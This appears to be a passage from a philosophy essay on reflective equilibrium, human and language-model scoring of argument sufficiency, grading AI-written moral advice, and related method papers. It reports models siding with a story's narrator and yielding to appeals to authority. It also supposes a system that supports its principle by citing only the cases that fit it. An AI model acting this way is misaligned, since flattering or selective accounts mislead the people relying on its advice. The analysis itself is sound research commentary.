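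Preparing the input is also a problem for programs that help people follow a debate. In *Arguing with Doubt*, Müller (2024) points out that someone who accepts a few arguments by intuition can easily take on inconsistent commitments without noticing. He wants a tool that would show her whether her position is coherent and, if it isn't, how to change it. The best-known formal approach records only which arguments attack which, and usually requires a person to accept any argument that nothing attacks. Müller cites a study of six collections of debates in which only 15 per cent of the relations between claims were conflicts, while 62 per cent were inferences. His system also represents support, and it lets people doubt an argument that nobody has attacked. A reader of Singer needs that freedom if she finds his principle doubtful but can't yet say what is wrong with it. Somebody still has to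 enter the arguments, though, and the tool can't check a position against a principle that nobody has thought of.

### A trolley argument worked out by hand

Philosophers who say they use reflective equilibrium seldom record each step. Rechnitzer (2022) does so in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* for a 2008 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In that article, Thomson argues that a bystander must not turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto one, though she had earlier thought this was permissible.

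The reconstruction begins with five commitments. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages. The driver of a trolley must steer it towards one workman if it would otherwise hit five. A bystander at a switch may turn the trolley in the same way. A bystander on a bridge must not push a large man into the trolley's path. Finally, duties not to interfere with people outweigh duties to help them. The reconstruction also includes two principles, that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one, and that we must not kill five if we can kill one instead. The first principle conflicts with the judgment about the bystander at the switch.

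Thomson could have removed the conflict at once by giving up that judgment, but the criteria Rechnitzer uses don't allow this. The judgment has strong independent credibility, and nothing so far shows whether the bystander at the switch is more like the driver or the man on the bridge. The process of adjusting commitments and principles in turn therefore continues.

Most of the work consists of adding cases. If the bystander could save the five by turning the trolley onto himself, he must not turn it onto the workman instead. If he has no such option, and wouldn't have taken it anyway, he still must not make someone else bear the burden of his good deed. Thomson argues that even an altruistic bystander, who would have given his own life, must not turn the trolley onto the workman, because the workman isn't required to make that sacrifice. By the seventh step, the principle that once conflicted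 with a fifth of her commitments supports many others, and Rechnitzer reverses the original judgment. In an eighth step, which is not in Thomson's article, Rechnitzer reduces ten principles to three.

Rechnitzer concludes that the reversal is defensible but that Thomson has not reached reflective equilibrium, so even the new judgment is not yet justified. The process used no background theories and did not compare rival positions, such as Thomson's earlier view, which kept the judgment about the bystander and rejected the principle. Rechnitzer also left out one of Thomson's cases and stipulated that the intuitions about the others are roughly equally strong. Thomson assumes a clear distinction between killing and letting die, which philosophers dispute. Rechnitzer needed 28 pages to assess a 16-page article on a very narrow question.

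The reversal itself is close to a single valid argument. Every bystander either would or would not give his own life to save the five, and neither kind may turn the trolley, so no bystander may turn it. As with Singer's argument, someone who is sure that the bystander may turn the trolley can reject one of the premises instead. The longer process gives her a reason not to reject one, because the principle on Thomson's side now accounts for many of her other judgments.

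However, these judgments give the principle less support than their number suggests. Thomson had no immediate opinion about the altruistic bystander, and reached her verdict partly from a principle that nobody has to give up their life to save five others. Rechnitzer still counts the verdict among the commitments that Thomson held independently of the process. If the verdict came from the argument, it adds little new evidence, and counting it separately is the kind of double counting that worried Daniels. The philosopher Frances Kamm has objected that we may sometimes draft people as soldiers even if we would not volunteer ourselves. A reader can assess this objection to one premise in a few minutes, and if it succeeds, the reversal loses much of its support.

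### A standard and a procedure

Many utilitarians advise people not to calculate consequences every time they act. They distinguish a standard, which determines whether an action is right, from a procedure for deciding what to do. Holists can similarly say that fit with a whole set of beliefs justifies a moral view, without expecting anyone to survey the whole set.

The inference from "nobody can assess the whole" to "judge arguments singly" needs at least one further premise. Someone might add that a standard of justification must be one that people can meet, since otherwise nobody has ever been justified in believing that slavery is wrong, which is very hard to accept. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that equilibrium is an ideal that people can approach to different degrees. A position can fit a person's judgments more or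 less well, and background theories can support it more or less strongly, although it is either consistent or not. They add that logicians and mathematicians have arguably reached equilibrium about elementary logic and arithmetic, which would show that people can meet the standard on some subjects.

This is a good reply to the charge that no one is justified at all, but it doesn't tell people how to get closer to equilibrium. In the example with four beliefs, the person stuck at 12 can reach 14 by changing one belief at a time only if her score first falls to 10 or lower. On the way, her beliefs grow more like the best outlook but fit together less well, so it is unclear whether she is making progress. Beisbart and Brun suggest that people with limited time might change only one or a few beliefs at each step, but they note that someone doing this may face several equally good changes and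 be unable to explore where each leads. They say that philosophers have hardly examined what counts as progress, and that nobody can say whether the method is too demanding until philosophers do.

Even if holists had no workable procedure, we should judge arguments singly only if that were the best procedure available, and there are several intermediate ones. A person can compare a few leading theories, as Rawls did, hold most of her beliefs fixed while she examines the rest, or ask other people for cases and principles she has overlooked. Rechnitzer recommends the last of these because the outcome depends so much on which examples a person happens to think of.

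### What a local check can find

If a few of a person's beliefs contradict each other, then her beliefs as a whole are inconsistent, whatever else she believes. Someone who finds a contradiction between four sentences can therefore report it with complete confidence. She can't infer consistency in the same way from finding no contradiction. Consider these three claims:

1. People ought to prevent what is very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant.
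2. By giving up her concert ticket, the nurse could have prevented something very bad without giving up anything morally significant.
3. The nurse did nothing wrong in buying the ticket.

A person can consistently hold any two of these three beliefs but not all three, at least if it is wrong not to do what one ought to do. Checking her beliefs in pairs would therefore not reveal the contradiction. A computer could quickly check all 9,453 pairs and 428,536 groups of three among 138 beliefs, but some contradictions may arise only when ten or fifty beliefs are taken together.

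Local checks are a good substitute for a wider assessment if an argument has few connections to a person's other beliefs, or if those connections are already well understood. Suppose a hospital committee agrees that patients should decide about their own treatment, and someone argues that the hospital should therefore provide interpreters for patients who need them. The members can judge the argument by asking whether patients can decide without understanding the doctor, and whether the hospital can afford interpreters. Their views on punishment or the moral status of animals are very unlikely to matter.

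Assessments of single arguments are much less reliable when an argument asks a person to give up a belief that supports many others. Singer's principle affects nearly everything a person buys, so she could find each purchase harmless, reject the principle for that reason, and never see that a different combination of beliefs would fit together better. These assessments can also mislead when several arguments share an unstated assumption. A reader who checked each of Thomson's steps separately might find no fault in any of them, and never ask whether the distinction between killing and letting die is clear enough to support them all.

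## How reliably people and language models score sufficiency

A check on a single argument is of little use if two careful people apply it and get different answers. Since 2017, researchers who train computers to judge arguments have asked people, and more recently language models, to score whether an argument's premises are enough to support its conclusion. How well people agree has depended heavily on the texts and on how the researchers asked the question.

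### Debate posts

Wachsmuth and colleagues collected 320 texts from online debate portals, ten on each side of 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. Seven of the researchers first tried out the scoring on 20 comments and agreed very little. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. Three experts then scored every text from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 15 aspects of quality.

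All three experts counted 304 of the texts as arguments. For local sufficiency, the majority score was low for 172 of these, medium for 119 and high for 13. For global sufficiency, it was low for 231, medium for 72 and high for one. The text that scored high on global sufficiency opposed the bottle ban and answered the environmental objection by pointing to compostable bottles.

To measure agreement, Wachsmuth and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means raters disagree systematically. Correcting for chance makes a big difference here. The experts all agreed on 44.7 per cent of the scores for global sufficiency, but three raters who each marked three quarters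 of the texts low and the rest medium, at random, would all agree on about 44 per cent.

Alpha was 0.44 for local sufficiency and 0.27 for global sufficiency, counting only the two experts who agreed best on each. Local sufficiency scores also correlated with persuasiveness scores (0.73). This may be because sufficient arguments persuade people, or because the experts thought better of the support in arguments that persuaded them.

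### Student essays

In the same year, Stab and Gurevych got much better agreement by asking a simpler question in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays* (2017). For each of 1,029 arguments from 402 student essays, they asked only whether the premises gave enough evidence for the claim, yes or no. After practising together on 20 arguments, three annotators independently judged 433 arguments from the collection. They agreed 91 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.77. In the full collection, 66 per cent of the arguments passed, whereas only 4 per cent of the debate posts had received the top mark for local sufficiency.

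The high agreement is probably due partly to the kind of mistake students make. A typical failed argument claims that tourism harms natural habitats but mentions only the Great Barrier Reef. People who disagree about tourism can still agree that one reef doesn't establish a general claim. Words such as "example", "my" and "friend" were among the best signs that an argument would fail.

Stab and Gurevych looked for the reasons annotators disagreed. Annotators often overlooked the word "can" in claims such as that television *can* harm communication, which a single example is enough to support. One annotator judged remarkably few arguments insufficient, and the ones he or she passed tended to be long. Other disagreements came from vague words. For example, whether three advantages show that city life offers "many opportunities" depends on what counts as many.

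Stab and Gurevych also tried out the other two tests of informal logic, with two annotators and 100 arguments. Agreement, measured by a similar statistic called kappa, was 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability. Few premises in the essays failed either test, and chance-corrected statistics tend to be low when nearly every item gets the same score. These figures may therefore be weak evidence that people agree about support and disagree about premises, which would favor the argument-by-argument view.

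A neural network that Stab and Gurevych trained on these judgments labelled 84 per cent of the arguments correctly. In 2021, Gurcke and colleagues tried to improve on it by using the definition of sufficiency more directly. They reasoned that if premises are enough for a conclusion, a program should be able to work out the conclusion from them. They hid each conclusion, had one language model write a replacement, and had a second model classify various combinations of the premises, the original conclusion and the replacement.

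They measured success by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that is high only when a program finds most of the arguments in each class and puts few others there by mistake.

| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Premises and original conclusion | 0.885 |
| Premises, original conclusion and generated conclusion | 0.885 |
| Premises only | 0.875 |
| Original conclusion only | 0.553 |
| Human annotators, for comparison | 0.883 |

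The best versions did as well as people, but the generated conclusions didn't improve the assessments. One reason is that a model can usually generate a conclusion that even bad premises support. For example, one student writes that playing the guitar cheers him up when his studies go badly, and concludes that we should all develop a hobby. The model generated the conclusion that playing an instrument was very important to him, which his premises support much better. Gurcke and colleagues examined 50 insufficient arguments by hand and found that the model had generated a sufficiently supported conclusion for 29 of them.

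The result for premises alone is more damaging. The program nearly matched the human annotators without receiving the conclusion, so it can hardly have been assessing whether the premises were enough to support it. Gurcke and colleagues suppose that students who write good premises also tend to draw conclusions that follow from them, and that the program learned to recognise good premises. They say that the available data can barely be used to study sufficiency as researchers define it.

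They also asked five new readers, with backgrounds in economics, computer science and medicine, to rate the sufficiency of 100 of the arguments from 1 to 5. Alpha for the original arguments was 0.23. The higher figure of 0.77 therefore seems to depend on training, shared guidelines and a yes-or-no question, as well as on the arguments.

### The first language models to score arguments

By 2023, general-purpose language models could follow scoring instructions without special training. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now long superseded, on the debate posts from 2017. Each prompt contained a text, its issue and a definition of one aspect of quality, and asked for a score from 1 to 3. Some prompts used the experts' definitions and others used simpler ones. Half of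 all the prompts also asked for an explanation. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues ran every prompt at least three times and treated each run as a separate annotator. They also recruited 108 students with no experience in the field.

| Who gave the scores | Alpha, local sufficiency | Alpha, global sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Three students per text | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, three runs | 0.69–0.79 | 0.69–0.75 |
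| PaLM 2, three runs, score only | 0.97–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 |
| PaLM 2, three runs, with explanation | 0.63 | 0.47–0.62 |

The experts' figures are lower than those from 2017 because they cover all three experts and not just the best pair. The students' figures overstate their agreement because, when a text had more than three sets of student scores, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three that agreed best. For cogency, which combines acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, this gave the students an alpha of 0.38. Romberg and colleagues, who used all the students' scores, found 0.23.

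The models' high figures show that each gave nearly the same answer when asked the same question again. To test whether the answers matched human ones, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used only texts that all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. PaLM 2 reached an alpha of up to 0.71 on some aspects of quality, such as whether the language suited the issue. But GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts on both kinds of sufficiency, and PaLM 2 systematically disagreed with the students on global sufficiency.

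Mirzakhmedova and colleagues recommend using models as additional annotators, because adding five sets of PaLM 2's scores to those of the three experts raised alpha across all 15 aspects from 0.40 to 0.50. But ten of the 28 pairs among these eight annotators compare PaLM 2 with itself. Adding a single set lowered alpha to 0.37, which suggests that the model agreed with the experts less well than they agreed with each other. The extra runs seem to add little independent evidence, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that repeated runs behave like different annotators.

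### Newer models

Researchers have since moved from scoring arguments separately to comparing them in pairs, which people find easier. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 freely downloadable models on almost 14,000 pairs of arguments across 20 topics, asking which argument was better in logic, rhetoric or dialectic. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with human choices at a kappa of 0.49. Fewer than 8 per cent of the models' answers changed over three runs.

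It is hard to say whether 0.49 is good, because only one person judged each pair, so the level of agreement between two people is unknown. Sufficiency also has a minor part in the study. Some prompts told the models to consider it when judging logic, but the models gave no separate answer about it.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides the best evidence that a recent model can match experts. The study used Gemma-4 31B, a Google model, to compare arguments in pairs, and checked the model's preferences against the three experts' scores from 2017. On a scale where 1 means two judges rank everything in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, the model agreed with the three experts at 0.47, 0.45 and 0.45, while the experts agreed with one another at between 0.43 and 0.55. The scores have been public since 2017, so the model may have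 been trained on them. The model also reported preferences only for logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality, even though its instructions mentioned sufficiency.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested whether rewarding good arguments improves moral judgment. They took 156 conflicts of duty from classic novels and had a smaller Gemma-4 model argue about each from a given ethical outlook, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. The model wrote eight answers at a time and compared them in pairs, and the researchers trained it to write more like the ones it chose. Before training, the smaller model picked the argument people preferred in 78.5 per cent of the debate pairs on which it answered consistently, close to the larger model's 80.4 per cent.

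After training, the model used words like "must" and "should" much more often, a style its own judgments had rewarded. On difficult moral choices, reordering the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But when given both sides of a personal conflict, it sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0 against 45.3 per cent). Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

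So a judge that often agreed with people about argument quality still did little to improve the model's moral judgments. This may be partly because the smaller judge's overall preferences followed its assessments of rhetoric more closely than its assessments of logic, while the larger judge's did the reverse. But even a perfect judge might not have helped much, because the model argued from whatever outlook it received, and a strong argument can start from a mistaken outlook.

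Studies of legal reasoning have found similar results. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models and three people assessed analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All six ranked the three methods of producing the analyses in the same order, but the models' scores shared a pattern that the people's scores did not. If researchers had used only models, they could have mistaken this shared pattern for accuracy.

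People's judgments aren't always a reliable standard either, especially on persuasiveness. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two legal experts compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of readers agreed about which argument was more persuasive 56 per cent of the time (alpha = 0.12). A persuasive argument need not be sufficient, so agreement about sufficiency may differ, but these low figures are a reason not to treat one expert's preference as the correct answer.

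### Error or different backgrounds

People may disagree about whether an argument is sufficient because some of them have made a mistake, or because they are reasoning correctly from different beliefs. In the second case, a majority score hides a real difference in belief. The annotator who overlooks "can" has clearly made a mistake. Two people who differ over how many opportunities count as "many" have not made one, though they disagree about the meaning of a word rather than in their moral outlook.

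Romberg and colleagues favour keeping the individual scores, and they show how much the results can depend on who does the scoring. On the debate posts, alpha for cogency was 0.37 among the experts, 0.23 among the students, 0.10 among people recruited online and 0.08 across all three groups combined. A program that reproduced the experts' average scores perfectly would still miss the students' averages by about 0.7 points on a three-point scale.

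These differences fit both explanations. Experts may agree more because they make fewer mistakes, or because they have similar training and opinions. Romberg and colleagues say they did not try to separate error from legitimate variation. The existing data would make this difficult, since only 24 of the 103 datasets they reviewed include individual scores, and only five record where the annotators stood on the issues. One of those five covers logical quality, but it has only one annotator per item, so it contains no disagreements to explain.

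Little of this material is moral, either. The student essays discuss television, city life and tourism, and the debate posts include disputes about evolution and bottled water. Many of the texts recommend a policy, so they depend on some view about what is good, but their weak points tend to be factual, such as a claim that rests on one example. None of the studies of the debate posts and essays reports separate agreement figures for moral arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used moral arguments for training, but they compared their judges with people only on debate arguments.

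Background beliefs should matter more in moral arguments that are not valid. An earlier example was the argument that a doctor should tell a patient his diagnosis because the patient has asked to know, has a business to hand over, and will probably find out anyway. Two people may accept all three premises and still disagree about whether they are enough, because one thinks people's control over their own lives matters most and the other thinks a doctor should above all spare people distress. The guidelines for scoring sufficiency don't specify which of these beliefs an annotator should assume.

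### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could test the two explanations by telling some raters what background to assume. Some raters would score the doctor's argument with no further instructions. Others would first read a short description of a person who values control over her life, or of one whose priority is to spare people distress, and then judge whether the premises should be enough for that person. Every rater would score the argument again some weeks later.

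Suppose the argument is sufficient relative to one background and insufficient relative to the other, and half the raters hold each background. If they make no mistakes, two raters chosen at random will agree half the time, but they will always agree once both reason from the same stated background. Now suppose the background makes no difference and each rater gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, at random. Two raters will then agree 58 per cent of the time (both right 49 per cent, both wrong 9 per cent), whether or not they have read a description of the background.

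| Cause of disagreement | Agreement, no background stated | Agreement, same background stated | One rater's agreement with herself later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different backgrounds | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Random error | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Real results would fall somewhere in between. Scoring the argument twice would not be enough by itself, because someone who always overlooks the word "can" will make the same mistake both times. Some raters may also be unable to reason from beliefs they reject. A description might improve agreement merely by making people read more carefully, so another group should get an irrelevant description of the same length. This control is at least as important for language models, since Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that even asking for an explanation could noticeably change the scores.

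The experiment should also include arguments whose premises are paired with the wrong conclusion. For example, the doctor's three premises could appear as reasons for telling the patient's employer. If raters score that version nearly the same as the original, they are judging how good the premises sound, and stating a background won't make their scores measure sufficiency.

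## What this means for grading single moral arguments written by AI

People now ask language models for moral advice, and other people or models grade the resulting arguments. Many raters in the scoring studies could not reliably score how well an argument's premises support its conclusion. A grader who can do so still has to decide what she is claiming about an argument when she grades it.

### What a grade can report

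The grader can report from the text whether the argument is valid, whether each premise is relevant, how strongly the premises would support the conclusion if they were true, and whether the writer has answered the obvious objections. She needs some general knowledge of the subject to recognise those objections, but people with very different moral views can share that knowledge. She cannot report that a reader should accept the conclusion, because that depends on whether the reader would do better to give up a premise instead.

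*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of how models reason about moral dilemmas, has this limit by design. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote lists of criteria, called rubrics, for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, such as whether the response lists the people affected, and each is weighted from −3 to +3. A response gains points for fulfilling criteria with positive weights and loses points for fulfilling those with negative weights, such as giving harmful advice. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, checks which criteria a response fulfils. Its F1 score against human experts was 76 per cent in the category where it did worst.

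The designers wanted the rubrics to reward good reasoning for either side of a dilemma. They had two groups of experts write careful analyses of the same 30 dilemmas and argue for opposite conclusions. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The rubrics did distinguish careful analyses from ones that experts had deliberately written to a lower standard. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias. But if analyses with opposite conclusions earn the same high score, a reader can't use the score to choose between the conclusions.

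The designers applied the rubrics to the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 produced before answering. On average, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. Results on weighing ranged from 27 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65 per cent for the largest Qwen3 model. The comparison may be unfair to Gemini, because developers of commercial models tend to release only summaries of this reasoning, and a summary has room for fewer considerations. The scores had almost no correlation with results on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, so a grader can't assume that a model good at proofs will also weigh moral reasons well.

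### Advice to a grader

A grader who follows the argument-by-argument view should score the inference and the replies to objections, and note beside the score that she has taken the premises for granted. The best reason to grade this way is that anyone, including someone who rejects the conclusion, can check her work against the text. The main drawback is that two arguments for incompatible conclusions can both get full marks, so a high mark will mislead readers who take it as an endorsement.

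On the intermediate view, the grader should describe at least two sets of background beliefs and judge, for each, whether someone who holds it should accept the conclusion or give up a premise. Readers can then look for the set closest to their own beliefs, which makes the grade much more useful for deciding what to think. But the grader chooses which sets to describe, and she can make almost any argument look good or bad through that choice.

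If the grader is a language model, it may also reason better from some moral outlooks than from others. A companion set to *MoReBench* contains 150 dilemmas with rubrics tied to particular ethical theories. On average, models scored 66 per cent when reasoning as Kantians and 65 per cent as utilitarians, but 57 per cent as contractarians, who hold that moral rules are terms that self-interested people would rationally agree to. These figures measure how well a model argues from a theory, and nobody has shown that they predict how well it judges what a person who holds that theory should accept.

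Holists should advise the grader to compare the argument's conclusion with rival principles, judgments about other cases and relevant background theories, as far as time allows, rather than treat the argument as the main thing to grade. If an AI system wrote the argument, she should also check whether the system's other verdicts fit the principle it relied on. Only this policy addresses whether anyone should accept the conclusion, which is what most people who ask for moral advice want to know. It is also by far the slowest, and two graders who stop at different points may disagree without either having made a mistake.

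### One argument, graded three ways

Suppose someone asks a language model whether to buy a new coat, and it writes this version of Singer's argument:

> You already own a warm coat, and the price of a new one would feed a hungry family for weeks. Hunger like theirs is terrible. When we can prevent something terrible without giving up anything that matters morally, we ought to do it, so it would be wrong to buy the coat. Other people could give instead, but most won't, and the family will still go hungry.

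A grader who uses no background will notice that the argument is missing a premise, that a second coat doesn't matter morally. She supplies it under the principle of charity, which makes the argument valid. On the three-point scale from the debate studies, she gives it 3 for local sufficiency. She gives it 2 for global sufficiency, because the text has a reply to the objection that others could help, but nothing on whether aid reaches the family or whether the principle would forbid nearly every pleasure in a person's life. She should write down the premise she supplied, since a grader who didn't supply it would have given a lower mark.

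A grader can learn something about the writing from these marks, but the reversed argument, which starts from the premise that the coat is innocent and concludes that the principle is false, would also get 3 for local sufficiency.

The grader can judge the argument against two stated backgrounds, that of Ruth, who thinks distance makes no moral difference, and that of Clara, who thinks morality must leave people room for lives of their own. If each is 80 per cent confident of the premises, the argument should leave Ruth about 83 per cent confident of the conclusion and Clara about 21 per cent, by the earlier calculation. She therefore grades it "sufficient for Ruth, insufficient for Clara" and notes that Clara's best reply is to count sacrifices over a whole life.

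The writer can also use this grade to see what to improve. The reply about other people who could give doesn't address Clara's objection. Suppose the text also defended judging each purchase separately, and this raised the probability Clara gives the conclusion before considering the main argument from 5 to 20 per cent. After considering the argument, she would be 56 per cent confident of the conclusion (0.20 divided by 1 − 0.80 × 0.80). The mark for local sufficiency would still be 3.

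The grader asks the system about related cases in separate conversations to check whether its answers are consistent with what its premises imply. The verdicts in this table are invented.

| Case | What the principle implies, if the purchase doesn't matter morally | The system's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A passer-by could save a drowning child by muddying his clothes | He must save the child | He must save the child |
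| A nurse buys a concert ticket | Wrong | Not wrong |
| A family takes a second holiday abroad | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Someone with no coat buys one for the winter | Nothing, since a first coat does matter | Not wrong |

The system's verdicts on the ticket and the holiday don't fit its argument about the coat. That isn't yet a contradiction, because the system might treat concerts and holidays as morally significant in a way that coats are not, so the grader has to ask about that too. If the system answers that none of these purchases matters morally, its answers are inconsistent, and the grader has learned that it asserted a principle in one case that it doesn't apply in others.

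A grader may find that a system uses Singer's principle to condemn buying a coat but not buying a ticket or a holiday. This inconsistency doesn't show that the argument about the coat is bad, just as a smoker's case against smoking is no weaker because he smokes. A system that condemned all three purchases would pass the consistency check, but that wouldn't make Singer's principle any more credible. The check is better evidence of how far to rely on the system's advice than of whether buying the coat is wrong.

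### Whether models judge related cases alike

None of the published tests described here used Singer's argument, but they show that a grader must design such a check carefully. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday moral dilemmas from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Superficial rewording changed the verdict in 7.5 per cent of cases. This is mostly noise, because verdicts also changed 4 to 13 per cent of the time when the models were given exactly the same text again. Retelling a dilemma from another person's point of view, with the content unchanged, changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts, with the changes concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

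Noise at this level can easily spoil a check that uses only a handful of cases. Suppose a system always accepts what its principle implies, except that each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of departing from its usual verdict. If the grader asks about five cases once each, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one answer will look like an inconsistency. If she asks about each case three times and takes the majority answer, the chance falls to 13 per cent. Repetition doesn't help with the effect of point of view, which would push all three answers the same way, so she also has to vary who tells the story.

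A model can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried training that made a model's verdicts depend less on the order of the options but hardly changed how often it sided with the narrator of a conflict.

| Model and prompt | Verdict changed with order | Sided with both narrators |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 14.3% | 45.3% |
| Untrained, four random examples | 4.3% | 48.8% |
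| Untrained, four examples chosen to correct the faults | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| Trained on its own preferred arguments | 6.6% | 44.0% |

Random examples reduced the model's sensitivity to the order of the options more than the training did, but they did not reduce its tendency to agree with whoever told the story. A grader who tested only the order of the options would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

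Models can also be too consistent. A good judge should change its verdict when the morally relevant facts change, but not when only the wording does. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested whether models respond to changed facts by altering 30 short moral scenarios so that they looked almost the same but meant something else. In one, a person who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves" became one who pays them off before "buying food for their children". People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. In the coat example, the grader therefore needs the case of the person with no coat, because a system that condemned that purchase too would be reacting to the word "coat".

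Letting a model reason longer before it answers doesn't reliably help it resist persuasion. According to *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), GPT-4o gave way to appeals to moral authority more often when it could reason at length first.

### When one source writes the whole set

Suppose the system passes all these checks, and the grader then asks it to defend the principle behind the coat argument. It supplies a theory of impartiality and ten judgments about other cases, all of which fit the principle. If ten people had reached those judgments independently, their agreement would be strong evidence for the principle. But one system wrote the argument, the theory and the judgments, so the fit between them may show only that it writes consistently, and may add no support for the argument.

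The system can produce this agreement without inventing anything. Suppose it could mention twenty cases, and its principle matches its verdicts in only half of them, which is no better than chance. It can still cite the ten that fit and leave out the rest. People defending a view do this too, but a reader can usually find other people who will bring up the missing cases.

A theory of impartiality from the same system also fails Daniels's independence constraint, unless it rests on something people can check elsewhere. Published figures on how much relief money reaches the hungry would count as independent support for one of the premises, even if the system found them.

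The grader can remove some of the dependence by choosing the cases herself and collecting the system's verdicts before she asks for an argument. The system then can't tailor its verdicts to a principle it hasn't yet stated, or leave out cases that don't fit it. But all its verdicts still come from the same training, so an error it learned there may appear in every one. A model from another developer helps to the extent that its errors are different, but she shouldn't assume they are, since developers train on much of the same text.

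Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. They first had models write grading rubrics, as the philosophers had done. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones, while its ordinary responses to the same dilemmas scored only 71 per cent. For the very small Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 81 and 54 per cent. A model may therefore be able to produce a consideration that it leaves out of a particular argument, which is another reason not to judge a system by one piece of its writing.

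Zhu and Lazar then revised the human rubrics. The benchmark's instructions require criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever line of argument they take. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this requirement and proposed new wording for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. The revision changed 44 per cent of the criteria. When GPT-oss-120b rescored the responses of 13 models, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

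Some of the human criteria were too demanding, because they combined several requirements or required a response to make a point in a particular way. When a human criterion and a model's criterion made much the same point about the same response, responses met the human one 81 per cent of the time and the model's 89 per cent. But in the revision, models rewrote the standard, reviewed it and used it to grade models' responses. I see no sign that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured their own responses, whose scores rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points against an average rise of 18.4. They may still have favoured criteria that models in general can easily meet.

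After the revision, the small Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5, above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6. Either small models handle these dilemmas almost as well as large ones, as Zhu and Lazar suggest, or the new criteria are too easy. To find out, one could use the revised criteria to rescore the analyses that experts had written to high and low standards. If the good analyses no longer scored much higher than the bad ones, the revision made the criteria too easy.

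### Labels that predict one another

Researchers have used agreement within a system's answers to train models, with good results, which may seem surprising if such agreement is weak evidence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a model that has learned only to predict text and a set of claims that nobody has marked as true or false. The aim is to find the set of labels that fits together best according to the model.

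The score for a set of labels is

> U = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

To compute mutual predictability, the program hides each label in turn, asks how probable the model finds it given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. An inconsistency is a pair of labels that cannot both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. The number α sets how much predictability counts. The search then goes as follows:

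1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the way that scores best.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often the larger the fall and the longer the search has run.
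5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the finished labels.

The repair in step 3 is necessary because contradictions lower the score only slightly. Runs begin with α at 50. At that value, if the logarithms are natural, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, while a fall in one label's probability from 0.80 to 0.76 lowers it by about 2.6. Wen and colleagues report that maximising U alone left many inconsistencies.

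They compared Llama models trained on these labels with the same models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) |
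| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

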